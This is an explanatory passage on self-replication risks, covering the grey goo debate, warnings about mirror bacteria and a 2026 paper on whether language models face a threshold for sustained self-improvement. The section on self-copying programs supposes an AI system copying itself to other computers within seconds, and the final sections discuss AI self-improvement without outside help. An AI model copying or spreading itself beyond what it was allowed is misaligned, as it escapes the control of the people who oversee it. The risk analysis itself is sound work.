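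The two sides therefore disagree less about physics than about effort and motive. If building a replicator takes a large organisation decades, the lack of a commercial reason to build one is a good safeguard. If it becomes easy, as Joy expected, one malicious group is enough to start runaway copying. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, prepared for the second possibility. According to Freitas and Merkle, its discussions and workshops led in 1999–2000 to guidelines for developing molecular replicators safely.

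### Mirror-image bacteria

In December 2024, scientists asked for restraint over a different replicator, the mirror bacterium, which does not yet exist. Many molecules in living things can take two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins and DNA in one form only. A mirror bacterium would be a cell made entirely of the reversed molecules.

CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes the warning from 38 scientists, who feared that mirror bacteria could escape the defences that keep ordinary bacteria in check. Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria recognise their targets largely by shape, and a reversed molecule has the wrong shape. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, said that almost everybody agrees making mirror life is "a very, very bad idea".

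The four premises fit mirror bacteria better than they fit grey goo. Ordinary bacteria already show that the design works, and its mirror image should work the same way, so nobody has to invent a builder. A mirror bacterium would have DNA, so it would inherit changes and evolve.

The bacterium's supply of raw material is less certain, because most food also comes in the wrong form. It would have to live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed version, such as carbon dioxide and glycerol, or acquire ways to use nutrients that do. Freitas's infrared satellites would not detect it. A germ can kill its hosts while making up a tiny share of their mass, so it would not give off as much heat as a machine that consumes the biosphere.

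Making the first mirror organism is still the main obstacle. Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), written for the research organisation RAND, estimates that scientists might be able to do it in 10 to 30 years. Cara's *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (2026) reports that some of the scientists who expect this to become possible are pushing for a ban on the research, or at least heavy restrictions.

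It is harder to agree on where a ban should begin. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, explains that mirror-image molecules could lead to better medicines and might help explain how life works. A mirror protein cannot multiply by itself, but each improvement in making such molecules also brings a mirror cell closer. Joy described this pattern in 2000 as "a sequence of small, individually sensible advances". The request concerning mirror bacteria is still much narrower than Joy's, which covered parts of three fields.

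### Programs that copy themselves

Joy compared replicating machines with replicating software, which he knew well from 25 years of work on computer networks. He thought a program copying itself out of control could at worst disable a computer or a network, whereas a physical replicator could do substantial damage to the physical world. Software can do more harm than he thought, since many computers control physical equipment, but the two kinds of copying do differ.

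Zhang and colleagues point out that copying a file depends on the computer's operating system, which is not part of the file. A program, including an AI system, supplies only information. People have already built the processor and memory, and they provide the electricity. In this respect a self-copying program resembles a virus, which needs a living cell to reproduce it. The program can spread only to computers that can run it.

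Self-replicating software is less worrying than a replicating machine because it cannot turn forests into computers. It is more worrying because it can copy itself in seconds, since it avoids the problems of parts, energy and raw materials that have held back physical replicators.

Joy thought that the step from an intelligent robot to one that copies itself would be small. Intelligence would help such a robot plan the copying, but the robot would still need a source of chips and other parts.

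### Borrowing the threshold for AI

In a July 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues suggest that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, face a threshold for sustained self-improvement like the one von Neumann proposed for machines that build machines. Attempts at self-improvement stall, get worse or depend on outside help below this threshold, but could continue without help above it.

They propose that crossing the threshold requires "introspection", the ability of a system to simulate its own operation and work out which parts to change. To do this, the system needs an adequate description of itself. They use a theorem about self-reference by the logician Stephen Kleene to show that such a program can exist. They judge that the available evidence does not show that current models have this ability in full.

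Zhang and colleagues call this a structural analogy and a hypothesis. They have no single number for a model's complexity, so they define the threshold by what a system can do. Some of their evidence is indirect. They cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models revising their own answers stopped improving after a few rounds, and other studies in which models trained on earlier models' output got worse. The second effect looks like von Neumann's degeneration, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it would occur even in a system with a perfect description of itself.

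The analogy between a self-replicating machine and a self-improving program holds best for self-description. Both need a usable description of their own structure, and a partial one is enough only if something else supplies the rest. The analogy breaks down at the next step, because a self-improving program must find a change and judge whether the result is better, and no part of von Neumann's design makes this judgement.
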